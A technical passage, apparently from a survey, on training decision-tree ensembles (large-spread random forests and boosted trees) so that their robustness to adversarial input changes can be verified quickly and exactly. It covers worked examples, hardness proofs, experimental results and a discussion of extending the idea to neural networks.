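The three-tree example shows how far the thresholds may have to move. With ε = 2, they must lie more than 4 apart. Suppose LSE draws each shift from between 2 and 3. It might first move the thresholds 10 and 12 by 2.2, to 7.8 and 14.2. When it adds the third tree, 17 is too close to 14.2, so it might move them by 2.5, to 19.5 and 11.7. That leaves 7.8 and 11.7 only 3.9 apart, and a shift of 2.1 moves them to 5.7 and 13.8. The thresholds 5.7, 13.8 and 19.5 satisfy the condition. But the first tree, which was trained to vote +1 only for values above 10, now does so for every value above 5.7, because LSE doesn't choose new classes for the leaves after moving a threshold.

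Larger budgets also allow fewer trees to split on the same feature. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.015, at most 34 trees can have a threshold within that range. The limit falls to five trees at ε = 0.1 and two at ε = 0.3. Any further trees have to use other features.

### Giving trees different features

For large ensembles, Calzavara and colleagues therefore added hierarchical training. It divides the features into groups, runs LSE separately on each group, and merges the results. For example, four groups of features with 25 trees each give an ensemble of 100 trees. Trees from different groups share no features, so their thresholds can't conflict.

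*Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) had already used separate features to make forests robust, in this case against an attacker who may change up to b features by any amount. Its method divides the features at random into 2b + 1 groups and trains one tree on each, so the attacker can affect at most b trees, a minority. With b = 2, at least three of the five trees are unaffected, although their votes may still be wrong. Such a forest is large-spread for every budget because its trees share no features. To improve accuracy, however, the method repeats the procedure with new random groups and combines all the trees. Trees from different rounds can share features, so the combined forest is usually not large-spread, and the method checks it with an approximate test.

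When the features are divided into separate groups, each tree can use only some of them and may miss patterns that involve the others. In the 2023 experiments, Calzavara and colleagues tried one to six groups for each ensemble and kept the setting with the best average of accuracy and robustness on separate validation data. Leaving the features undivided was best for 18 of the 24 ensembles. The other six all had 101 trees and included every 101-tree ensemble trained for the largest budget.

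Training was usually quick. For the smallest budgets, training an ensemble of 101 trees of depth 6 took at most 35 seconds. For the largest budgets, it took 137 seconds on images of digits but 1,835 seconds on the spam dataset Webspam, where many thresholds lie close together because some important features are nearly always close to 0. Training 75 trees on the same data took only 145 seconds, so about a third more trees took nearly 13 times as long, which suggests that LSE was close to running out of room for thresholds.

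### Accuracy and robustness

Calzavara and colleagues tested the method on four two-class tasks. Two were telling images of 2 from 6 in MNIST and T-shirts from dresses in Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The other two were detecting malware (the REWEMA dataset) and spam web pages (Webspam). The datasets have between 254 and 784 features. For each task and budget, the researchers trained ensembles of 25 trees with depth 4 and of 101 trees with depth 6, and compared them with ordinary random forests of the same size.

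The table gives the results for 101 trees under an L∞ budget. A range means that the verifier for ordinary forests did not finish on every input.

| Data | ε | Standard accuracy, ordinary | Standard accuracy, large-spread | Robust inputs, ordinary | Robust inputs, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.005 | 99% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
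| Fashion-MNIST | 0.005 | 96% | 96% | 91% | 93% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| REWEMA | 0.005 | 98% | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Webspam | 0.0002 | 94% | 91% | 88% | 90% |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

On MNIST, the large-spread condition did not reduce standard accuracy at any budget. On REWEMA, it lowered accuracy by 9 points at the smallest budget and 10 at the largest. Calzavara and colleagues call the overall loss acceptable and note that accuracy stays well above the share of the larger class, which is 50% for REWEMA and 70% for Webspam. That is a low standard for a malware detector, since the REWEMA model meets it even though its error rate rises from 2% to 12%.

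Adding trees helped less under the large-spread condition. On REWEMA, an ordinary forest of 25 trees already reached 88%, so the condition removed nearly all the benefit of having 101 deeper trees. On Webspam at the largest budget, the large-spread ensemble of 101 trees did worse than the one with 25 trees, with a standard accuracy of 85% against 89% and a robust share of 82% against 85%. MNIST was the exception, with the larger ensemble raising the robust share at ε = 0.015 from 83% to 94%.

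For all four tasks, the large-spread ensembles were at least as robust as the ordinary forests. Calzavara and colleagues describe this as a by-product of the large-spread condition, since an attacker can no longer fool several trees by changing one feature. But they compared their ensembles only with forests trained without any defence, so the experiments don't show whether large-spread training makes trees more robust than the several robust training methods that already existed.

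The robustness on REWEMA may also be a poor guide to robustness against real malware. Calzavara and colleagues found that the large-spread ensembles gave more importance to categorical features and to features with a few ordered values. A budget of 0.015 is usually too small to change such a feature from one value to another. This also explains why the robust share for 101 trees at that budget is 88% under L1, L2 and L∞ alike. Someone who writes malware may be able to change a categorical feature to another value, and the proof doesn't cover that.

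The image budgets are also small. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.015 is less than four of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness. The neural network experiments described earlier used budgets of 0.1 to 0.3 on MNIST, with all ten digits, so the 94% doesn't show an improvement on those networks' certified accuracies.

### Verification time compared with SILVA

Calzavara and colleagues measured the gain in speed by comparing CARVE with SILVA, a complete verifier for arbitrary tree ensembles under L∞ budgets. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) describes how SILVA works. It starts with the box of all allowed inputs and computes which leaves of each tree those inputs can reach. If the reachable leaves don't determine the class, SILVA splits the box along one tree's thresholds and examines each part. It then does the same with the next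 tree wherever the class is still undecided.

In the three-tree example, the box is the range of x₁ from 9 to 13. SILVA can divide it at 10, the first tree's threshold. The second and third trees vote +1 up to 10, and the first and third trees vote +1 above it. The class is +1 in both parts, so one division proves that the ensemble is robust. In a large ensemble, the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of trees. Ranzato and Zanella verified forests of depth 5 on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, with all ten digits and a budget of one brightness step. This took 4 seconds for 25 trees, 576 seconds for 50 trees and 8,289 seconds for 75 trees, even though they limited the last run to 60 seconds per image.

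Calzavara and colleagues compared the verifiers on the MNIST ensembles with 101 trees at ε = 0.015, where SILVA's results had been most uncertain. They allowed each verifier 60 seconds and 64 GB of memory per image.

| Verifier and model | Total time | Largest memory use | Images without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SILVA, ordinary forest | 14,448 s | 64 GB | 190 |
| CARVE, large-spread ensemble | 129 s | 0.03 GB | 0 |

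The test set has about 4,200 images, so CARVE took about 0.03 seconds per image on average. Most of that is probably startup and model loading, because visiting fewer than 13,000 nodes should take much less time.

CARVE was 112 times as fast as SILVA in total, but this figure depends on the time limit. The 190 images on which SILVA failed could account for as much as 11,400 of its 14,448 seconds. With a limit of 120 seconds, SILVA took 22,220 seconds and CARVE was 172 times as fast. The number of failures is more informative. SILVA failed on 434 images with a limit of one second and on 166, about 4% of the images, with a limit of three minutes. Raising the limit to ten minutes didn't settle any of those 166.

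The two verifiers ran on different models, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the training. Calzavara and colleagues say they wanted to compare current practice with their proposal as a whole. They did not report how long SILVA takes on the large-spread ensemble. It might be faster there, because fewer trees respond to a change in any one feature. But the trees that an attacker can fool respond independently, so dividing the box might still produce very many parts. The polynomial bound follows from the proof and doesn't depend on this comparison.

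The comparison also includes a case that was unusually hard for SILVA. Across the four tasks, with a limit of only one second per input, SILVA left visible uncertainty in the robust share for three of the 24 ordinary forests, none of them for REWEMA or Webspam. Large-spread training therefore lowered the malware detector's standard accuracy by about 10 points to speed up verification on a forest that an existing verifier could already handle. The guarantee matters more for larger forests or for inputs that an attacker chooses so that verification will be slow.

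Other experiments confirm that verification time is hard to predict without such a guarantee. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) compares methods that train trees to resist attack. It reports that verification times for these models ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and grew exponentially with model size. It also states that no method had been designed for low verification time, but this overlooks LSE.

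### A fixed budget, two classes and one vote per tree

The user has to choose ε before training. The resulting ensemble allows fast exact verification for that budget and any smaller one, but a larger budget requires a new ensemble. Choosing a large ε as a precaution can lower accuracy. On Webspam, raising ε from 0.0002 to 0.0006 lowered the standard accuracy of the larger ensemble from 91% to 85%. With an ordinary forest, the user can choose the budget after training and run SILVA with several values, although some runs may not finish.

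CARVE also handles only two classes. Calzavara and colleagues point out that one can split a problem with more classes into several two-class problems, for example by training one ensemble per digit to separate that digit from the rest. But the verdict on the whole problem isn't automatically exact. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) show in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* that verifying several classes by a simple reduction to two can give incorrect results.

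Because the separate ensembles all receive the same input, attacks on two of them can conflict if their thresholds lie close together, even if each ensemble is large-spread by itself. The attacks on the first two trees in the original example conflicted in the same way. Separate checks can still prove robustness when every ensemble keeps its output for all allowed inputs, because the final class then can't change either. But if an attack can change one ensemble's output, separate checks can't always determine whether the final class can change. Spacing the thresholds across all the ensembles would make the attacks independent again, but for ten digits it would mean fitting about ten times as many trees into the same features.

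The algorithm also relies on every tree having an equal vote. Fooling any tree gains the attacker one vote, so the best attacks to combine are always those that change the input least. Boosted ensembles, which practitioners often prefer for their accuracy, add up numerical scores instead, so a small input change that targets one tree may shift the total less than a larger change that targets another.

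## 2024–2025: the method extended to boosted trees, and where it stops working

In a boosted ensemble, the class depends on whether the sum of the trees' scores reaches a threshold. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. In 2024 Stefano Calzavara, Lorenzo Cazzaro, Claudio Lucchese and Giulio Ermanno Pibiri extended verifiable learning to these models in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*. The version published at a security conference in 2025 adds experiments.

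### Gain against cost

One example from the paper is a tree that outputs 0.2 for the input (9.1, 0.1), whose correct class is −1. Higher outputs favour +1. Raising x₁ by about 1 changes the output to 0.3, a gain of 0.1 for the attacker, and raising x₂ by about 5 changes it to 0.8, a gain of 0.6. The larger gain requires a larger change to the input, so the attacker's better choice depends on the other trees. CARVE, the verifier for voting ensembles, only has to sort attacks by the size of the input change, which is not enough for boosted trees.

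The large-spread condition still keeps attacks on different trees from interfering, so their gains add up. The verifier must therefore find the largest total gain an attacker can achieve within the allowed perturbation. The ensemble is robust exactly when that gain is too small to change the predicted class.

In this example, an ensemble has three trees that share no features. It outputs +1 when the sum of their scores is positive, and here the sum is 9. The table lists the leaves that would help an attacker.

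| Leaf | Changes needed | Gain | L∞ cost | L0 cost | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A, first leaf | x₁ by 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Tree A, second leaf | x₁ by 0.4, x₂ by 0.5, x₃ by 0.3 | 8 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Tree B | x₄ by 0.4, x₅ by 0.3 | 6 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Tree C | x₆ by 0.2, x₇ by 0.6 | 4 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.8 |

Under an L∞ budget, changing one feature doesn't reduce how far the attacker can change another, so the verifier can treat each tree separately. It takes the best leaf the attacker can reach in each tree and adds up the gains. With ε = 0.4, the attacker can gain 2 from tree A and 6 from tree B. The total falls from 9 to 1, and the ensemble is robust. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can reach tree A's second leaf, the gain rises to 14, and an attack exists.

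This takes one pass through each tree, so the running time is O(N) for an ensemble with N nodes. Andriushchenko and Hein's method for stumps is similar but splits the problem by feature. Large-spread ensembles allow a split by tree, and the trees can have any depth.

### When the trees share one budget

Under the L0, L1 and L2 norms, an attacker who uses more of the budget on one tree has less left for the others. The researchers solve this with a version of the table-filling algorithm for the knapsack problem. It goes through the trees in order and records the largest gain possible for each amount of budget. At each tree, it either skips the tree or picks one of its leaves and adds that leaf's gain to the best result already recorded for the remaining budget.

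For the three trees above and an L0 budget of 4 features, the table looks like this.

| Trees considered | 0 features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| A and B | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The last entry comes from attacking trees B and C, which requires changing 2 features for each and gains 6 + 4 = 10. That lowers the total to −1, so the ensemble is not robust when the attacker may change 4 features. With 3 features, the largest gain is 8, so the ensemble is robust. An attacker who always took the biggest gain first would choose tree A's second leaf and miss the attack.

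L1 costs are rarely whole numbers, so the verifier first multiplies them by a power of 10. The costs 0.4, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.8 become 4, 12, 7 and 8, and a budget of 1.5 becomes 15. Attacking B and C uses exactly 15, so an attack exists. With a budget of 1.4, the largest gain is 8 and the ensemble is robust. For L2 budgets, the algorithm adds up the squared costs and compares the sum with ε².

For a budget of 1.5, the table has 16 columns when the costs have one decimal place and 1,500,001 when they have six. Each extra digit multiplies the work by ten, so the running time is not polynomial in the length of the input. The verifier can keep the table small by rounding the costs down and the budget up. Its proofs remain valid, but it is no longer complete, because it may report attacks that don't exist.

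### Why L1 and L2 budgets remain hard

No algorithm can avoid this problem in general unless P = NP. The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up exactly to a target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, the proof uses three stumps, each with its own feature. The first outputs 3 if x₁ > 3 and 0 otherwise, and the other two do the same with 5 and 6. The ensemble outputs +1 if the stumps' total reaches the target, and the L1 budget equals the target. Every feature starts at ¼, so the total is 0 and the class is −1.

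Getting 3, 5 or 6 from a stump uses just over 2.75, 4.75 or 5.75 of the attacker's perturbation budget, respectively. If the target is 8, an attack exists, because the stumps worth 3 and 5 reach it and together use just over 7.5. If the target is 10, the stumps worth 5 and 6 would reach 11 but use just over 10.5, which exceeds the budget, and those worth 3 and 6 would reach only 9. So no attack exists, just as no selection of the numbers adds up to 10.

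For m numbers, every feature starts at 1/(m + 1), so the total cost is less than the total score by under 1. A successful attack therefore needs scores that add up to at least the target but less than the target plus 1. Since the scores are whole numbers, their sum must equal the target.

Each stump uses a different feature, so the ensemble is large-spread for every budget. The knapsack ensembles that Wang and colleagues built in 2020 are too, and their proof covers both L1 and L2. The later paper only sketches the L2 case, and the sketch contains an error. For the numbers 3 and 4 and the target sum 5, it sets the thresholds and scores to 9 and 16, and the budget and target score to 25. An attacker can reach both scores with an L2 perturbation of about 18, which is within the budget, although no selection of 3 and 4 adds up to 5.

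*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* also states the hardness theorem for L0 budgets, but that part cannot be right unless P = NP. An L0 attacker can't change more features than the model has, so the table-filling algorithm needs at most one more column than there are features and runs in polynomial time. The error is in the reduction, which creates s features for each number s. The number 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write but would need a million features, so the reduction can take exponential time.

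The large-spread condition allows exact verification of boosted trees in polynomial time under L∞ and L0 budgets, but not under L1 or L2. For voting ensembles, it does so under all four norms.

### Training with forbidden thresholds

The 2023 training method moved thresholds after training the trees, without updating the leaves. The new method changes LightGBM, a widely used library for boosted trees, to enforce the condition during training. Once a tree splits a feature at a threshold, later trees cannot split that feature within 2ε of that threshold. LightGBM then chooses the best split among the remaining thresholds and fits the leaf scores to it. Later trees can correct some of the errors that the restriction causes.

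Training may run out of allowed thresholds and stop early, but it still returns a usable model. Running out is most likely under L0 budgets, where later trees cannot use a feature that an earlier tree has used. Webspam, for example, has 254 features. If every tree had 16 leaves and split on 15 different features, only 14 features would be left after 16 trees.

### Accuracy

The researchers used three of the four two-class tasks from 2023. For each task, they tuned two boosted ensembles of up to 500 trees for accuracy, one ordinary and one large-spread. The table shows the results at the largest budget for each norm. A result is given as a range where the verifier for ordinary ensembles did not settle every input within 10 seconds.

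| Data and budget | Standard accuracy, ordinary | Standard accuracy, large-spread | Robust inputs, ordinary | Robust inputs, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, L∞ 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST, L0 3 | 97% | 96% | 86% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST, L1 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 72% | 66% |
| MNIST, L∞ 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 75–95% | 97% |
| MNIST, L0 3 | 99% | 99% | 23–65% | 96% |
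| MNIST, L1 0.15 | 99% | 99% | 80–88% | 84% |
| Webspam, L∞ 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 61–97% | 96% |
| Webspam, L0 3 | 99% | 96% | not measured | 79% |
| Webspam, L1 0.004 | 99% | 96% | not measured | 89% |

The condition did not reduce standard accuracy under L∞ budgets and reduced it by at most 3 points under the others. On Webspam, more than 90% of L0 problems for the ordinary ensemble timed out, so the researchers reported no robustness figure for it. The large-spread ensemble's 79% there is only 9 points above the larger class's 70% share.

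Large-spread training didn't always make the ensembles more robust. On Fashion-MNIST under the largest L1 budget, the robust share fell from 72% to 66%. The researchers attribute such cases to the large-spread ensemble being noticeably smaller than the ordinary one. As in 2023, they didn't compare large-spread ensembles with ensembles trained to resist attack.

They also compared the new ensembles with the voting ensembles of Calzavara and colleagues, using 101 trees for each. On Webspam with an L∞ budget of 0.0006, standard accuracy rose from 85% to 97% and the robust share from 82% to 96%. On Fashion-MNIST at 0.015, standard accuracy rose from 92% to 97%, but the robust share fell from 89% to 88%. Part of the gain on Webspam comes from boosting itself, since ordinary boosted trees reach 99% there and ordinary forests 94%. The experiments leave out REWEMA, the malware dataset on which the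 2023 method had its worst result, a loss of about 10 points, so they don't show whether boosting would help there.

### Verification time, and the exception on MNIST

For the timing experiment, the researchers trained new ordinary ensembles with the same number of trees and nodes as the large-spread ones. They verified 500 test inputs, using SILVA for the ordinary ensembles and their own program, CARVE-GBM, for the large-spread ones. The table gives total times under L∞ budgets.

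| Data | ε | SILVA, ordinary | CARVE-GBM, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.005 | 172 s | 12 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 290 s | 3 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 1 s | 13 s |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 4 s | 4 s |
| MNIST | 0.03 | 3 s | 3 s |
| Webspam | 0.0004 | 216 s | 5 s |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 989 s | 4 s |
| Webspam | 0.0008 | 2,142 s | 4 s |

CARVE-GBM was more than 800 times as fast on Fashion-MNIST at the largest budget. Under L0 and L1 budgets, it was faster than the exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues in every case. The largest gap was on Webspam under L0, where CARVE-GBM took 2 seconds and the exact method took 902.

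On MNIST under L∞ budgets, however, the ordinary ensembles were at least as quick to verify. The researchers have no clear explanation, except that some instances of an NP-hard problem can be easy.

On MNIST, training a smaller model seems to have been enough to make verification quick, without any rule about thresholds. In the accuracy experiment, the researchers tuned the ordinary ensemble for accuracy alone, allowing up to 500 trees with up to 256 leaves each. At ε = 0.03, SILVA failed to settle about 20% of the images within 10 seconds each, which for 500 images would mean about 1,000 seconds spent on timeouts alone. In the timing experiment, the ordinary ensemble was the same size as the large-spread one, and SILVA needed only 3 seconds for all 500 images. The two ordinary ensembles were both boosted and trained for the same task, so the difference in verification time probably comes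 mostly from their size.

This weakens the claim that the large-spread condition makes these models tractable in practice. On Fashion-MNIST and Webspam, ordinary ensembles of the same size remained slow, so size can't fully explain the difference there. But, as in 2023, the researchers didn't report running SILVA on the large-spread ensembles, so their results don't separate the effect of spacing the thresholds from that of the new algorithm. Someone who only needs to verify a fixed set of inputs could reasonably try a small ordinary ensemble first, though it would have no linear bound for inputs an attacker chooses.

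*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* provides independent evidence that the training method affects verification time, although it didn't test large-spread ensembles. On each of its six datasets, the slowest models took about 100 times as long to verify as the fastest. Ordinary boosted trees took about a tenth as long as random forests. But the number and depth of trees were tuned separately for each method, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of model size.

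### Spam on Twitter

The 2025 version adds two datasets from Twitter, one for detecting spam accounts and one for detecting spam links. Some features are cheap for a spammer to change, such as the number of tweets per day. The researchers verified three properties from earlier work on security classifiers, each of which limits how far the model's score can move:

- *Stability* limits the change in score when one cheap feature takes any value.
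- *Maximum score decrease* limits how far changes to cheap features can lower the score.
- *Small neighbourhood* limits the change in score when every feature moves by at most a set number of standard deviations.

Each property needs its own version of the large-spread condition. For stability, only one tree may test the chosen feature. For the small-neighbourhood property, thresholds on the same feature in different trees must differ by more than twice the allowed number of standard deviations.

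All three properties held for every test input, and each check took between 1 and 12 seconds, even for the 63,401 test links. Standard accuracy was between 93% and 99%, at most 2 percentage points below the best ordinary ensemble. The first large-spread model for the links recognised spam poorly, so the researchers had to give spam examples more weight in training.

These properties are weaker than local robustness. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the input is spam, and the stability property allowed it to change by up to 8. A score could fall from 4 to −4, which lowers the probability of spam from 98% to 2% and changes the class. The limit on the decrease, about 3.9, is more useful because an input with a spam probability above 98% would still count as spam after the change. But the experiment let the attacker change only one easy-to-change feature at a time, and a real spammer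 could change several.

### Other restrictions and other verifiers

A different restriction requires that no tree's output falls when a given feature rises. The sum of the outputs then can't fall either, so a verifier can easily check this property one tree at a time. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) applied this restriction to boosted trees that predict where an earthquake makes the ground slide sideways. In the restricted model, stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk, but accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 82.5% without the restriction.

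It still broke rules that involve several features or a fixed limit. One such rule was that the model should not predict sliding at a site more than 2.5 kilometres from the nearest open slope or bank when the shaking is weak. Among 33 variants, Kumar found none that satisfied all four rules with an accuracy above 80%. The loss of accuracy is much larger than with large-spread training, but Kumar's restriction directly limits how the prediction may depend on a feature, whereas the large-spread condition limits where trees may place their thresholds.

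Other researchers have kept ordinary ensembles and built better verifiers for harder questions. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad et al., 2025) asks whether changing a chosen set of features can change the output a lot. It proves that this problem is NP-hard and translates it into constraints for a solver. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many regions of the input space contain such cases, with a guaranteed limit on the error at a stated confidence. Its authors tested their program on 3,194 problems with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees. Both questions concern the whole input space, while the large-spread algorithms verify one input at a time. The Venice researchers left global properties to future work.

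Their experiments also cover only two-class tasks, a limitation the conference's reviewers raised. As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the large-spread results. A July 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, has a paragraph on models designed to be verifiable that mentions logic-gate networks and training for stable ReLU neurons, but no method for trees.

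## Whether the tree result carries over to neural networks

Calzavara and colleagues ended their 2023 paper with a plan to apply verifiable learning to neural networks, and *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* repeated the plan. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such an attempt. The *Publications* page of Lorenzo Cazzaro, who worked on both papers, runs to 2025 and lists later work on poisoning and watermarking decision trees, but none on networks that are easy to verify.

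The closest counterpart to the tree result for neural networks is a framework by Matteo Francobaldi and Michele Lombardi at the University of Bologna. Dore, Marongiu and Murgia, in *Formal Safety Assessment of Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as an architecture and a training procedure that together ensure a network has the properties its designer specifies. It uses a conservative estimate of the network's possible outputs and trains on counterexamples. In a doctoral thesis, Francobaldi reports that it matches the accuracy of methods built for one particular property. The framework's guarantee covers properties chosen before training, whereas the tree result lets a complete verifier determine local robustness at any input.

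### What the tree proof uses

The polynomial bound for large-spread ensembles depends on six properties. In the table, a component is a tree in an ensemble or a neuron in a network.

| Property | Does an ordinary ReLU network have it? |
|---|---|
| Each test reads one feature | No, a first-layer neuron adds up all the inputs |
| A component's output stays constant until a test changes its result | No, a neuron that is on changes its output with every change in its sum |
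| Tests on the same feature in different components lie more than 2ε apart | No |
| The model combines its components once, by vote or by sum | Only with one hidden layer |
| Each component is easy to verify alone | Yes |
| The designer knows ε before training | Yes, if the designer chooses it, as in certified training |

One-feature tests and spaced thresholds together ensure that the smallest attacks on different trees change different features. In a dense network, changing one input changes every sum in the first layer. For example, two neurons might compute x + y and x − y. Raising y raises one sum and lowers the other, so the best attack on one neuron can undo the best attack on the other, the same conflict as between the trees with thresholds 10 and 12.

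The lack of constant outputs matters less if the neurons are stable. Suppose two subnetworks share an input x between −1 and 1, and output 3 + x and 3 − x. Each output can fall to 2, so bounding them separately proves only that their sum is at least 4, although it is always 6. But if all the neurons in both subnetworks are stable, both outputs are linear, and a verifier can add them before computing the bound.

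This suggests a network counterpart to the large-spread condition. If a network adds up the outputs of many subnetworks, the condition is that, around a given input, no two subnetworks with unstable neurons share an input coordinate. The stable subnetworks then add up to a linear function, which splits into one term per coordinate. A verifier can add each term to the unstable subnetwork that uses that coordinate, if there is one, and check each unstable subnetwork separately under an L∞ budget, with an exact result. The spacing of thresholds guarantees the condition around every input for trees, but guaranteeing it for networks is difficult.

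Depth is a separate obstacle. An ensemble adds up its trees' outputs once, while a deep network feeds the outputs of one layer into the next, so a small change can affect later neurons in many ways. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verifying deep networks is NP-hard even with six neurons per layer, in a version of the problem that leaves a margin for error around the decision boundary.

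Calzavara and colleagues mention one possible link to networks. Earlier research on ensembles of models found that large margins and sufficiently different gradients are necessary and sufficient for certified robustness. Spacing out the thresholds has a similar effect in that it makes trees respond to different changes in the input. But that research is about how robust an ensemble is, which doesn't determine how long a complete verifier takes.

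### Boundaries that always meet

A first-layer neuron switches on or off at the points where its weighted sum is zero. These points form a line when there are two inputs, and a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space when there are more. Any two such boundaries are either parallel or meet.

If two neurons compute the sums x + 2y − 4 and 2x + y − 5, both sums are zero at (2, 1), so both neurons are unstable around that point for every ε above 0. Training can move the point where their boundaries meet by changing the weights, but it can remove that point only by making the boundaries parallel, and then both neurons respond to the same combination of inputs.

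With d inputs, any d first-layer neurons have a point where all their sums are zero, provided that no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others'. All 2ᵈ combinations of on and off occur around that point. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 784 such neurons are all unstable together somewhere in the unbounded input space, and no training method can prevent this. The boundaries of neurons in later layers can bend, so they need not all meet, but the first layer is enough to rule out the guarantee.

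Tree thresholds on different features also meet. The boundaries x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 5 cross at (10, 5), but this is harmless under an L∞ budget because changing x₁ doesn't limit how far the attacker can change x₂. Crossing at a right angle isn't enough to make boundaries harmless. The boundaries x + y = 0 and x − y = 0 also cross at a right angle, but both neurons depend on both inputs, and the earlier example with these sums needed three cases.

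Real inputs are usually bounded, so two neurons' boundaries can meet outside the range of allowed inputs. Suppose x and y lie between 0 and 1, and two neurons compute x + 0.1y − 0.3 and x − 0.1y − 0.7. Their boundaries meet at (0.5, −2), outside the allowed square. For ε below 0.18, no point in the square makes both neurons unstable. But both neurons respond almost entirely to x, so they are little more useful to the network than two thresholds on x.

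Even if the boundaries are parallel, only a limited number fit. If every input ranges from 0 to 1, a neuron's weighted sum spans an interval whose length is the sum of its absolute weights. A perturbation shifts the weighted sum by at most ε times that length in either direction. Boundaries must therefore be more than 2ε times that length apart, so at most 34 fit at ε = 0.015, the same limit as for trees that share a feature.

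The remaining option is to keep neurons stable near the data, which is the purpose of the stability losses. That may be enough for inputs that resemble the training set, but it gives no bound for an input near a crossing.

### Networks with separate inputs

The tree argument transfers to networks whose parts share no inputs. For example, suppose a network has ten subnetworks, each with its own group of inputs, and a final neuron that adds up their outputs. Suppose also that around some input, each subnetwork has 10 unstable neurons.

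A verifier that treats this as one network may face 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Under an L∞ budget, however, the change to one group of inputs doesn't restrict the changes to the others, so

smallest total = sum of the ten smallest outputs.

The verifier can find each subnetwork's smallest output separately by solving at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear programs, or at most 10,240 for all ten subnetworks. If the designer also limits each subnetwork to ten hidden neurons in total, the bound holds around every input and for every ε, so nobody has to choose ε before training.

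A neural additive model takes this separation to its limit, with one subnetwork per feature. It computes

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where β₀ is a constant. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) introduced the design to make predictions easier to interpret, since a user can plot each function and see how a feature affects the score.

Additive networks, which sum the outputs of a separate subnetwork for each feature, are provably easy to verify under L∞ budgets for any number of features if they use ReLU neurons and a fixed number of layers. A subnetwork with one input and one hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most 101 linear pieces. Its smallest output lies at the end of a piece, so a verifier needs to check at most 102 points. For 784 features, that means fewer than 80,000 evaluations of very small networks. More layers allow more pieces, but the number stays polynomial in the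 width if the depth is fixed. The method also works for several classes, because the difference between two additive scores is itself additive. It is the network counterpart of the method for decision stumps, which also splits the total by feature.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separation to look for the smallest set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the predicted class while the others change within the budget. If that set is empty, the model is stable at that input. Suppose the score is 2 and changes to three features can lower it by 0.5, 1.2 and 1.5. Together they can lower it by 3.2, so the class can change. Fixing the third feature leaves a possible drop of 1.7, so that feature alone is a sufficient explanation.

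Their algorithm bounds each feature's effect separately and in parallel until it can sort the features by influence. It then uses binary search to find how many of the most influential features to fix, so the number of further checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. For general networks, the same task can require solving exponentially many verification problems, each of which is NP-hard.

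The separation fails under an L1 budget, because the subnetworks share it. Two ReLU neurons can imitate the stumps from the L1 hardness proof for boosted trees. For a whole number s, let a subnetwork compute

ReLU(2x − s) − ReLU(2x − 2s).

Suppose a network adds the outputs of several subnetworks, each with its own input x and whole number s. Starting from x = 0, each subnetwork's output never exceeds the size of the change to x, and equals it only at x = 0 and x = s. An attacker whose L1 budget equals a target can make the outputs add up to that target if and only if some of the whole numbers do. Verifying such networks under L1 budgets is therefore NP-hard, even when each subnetwork has only one input and two neurons. As with boosted trees, a verifier can still get valid bounds by dividing the budget into small steps and filling in a table.

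### What a network loses without interactions

An additive model can't represent a rule that depends on how two features combine. Suppose the class should be A when two inputs, each 0 or 1, are equal, and B when they differ. Every additive score satisfies

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0).

The two scores on the left therefore can't both be positive while the two on the right are both negative. For the same reason, a model that is additive in pixels can't detect whether two neighbouring pixels match, which is the simplest way to find an edge in an image.

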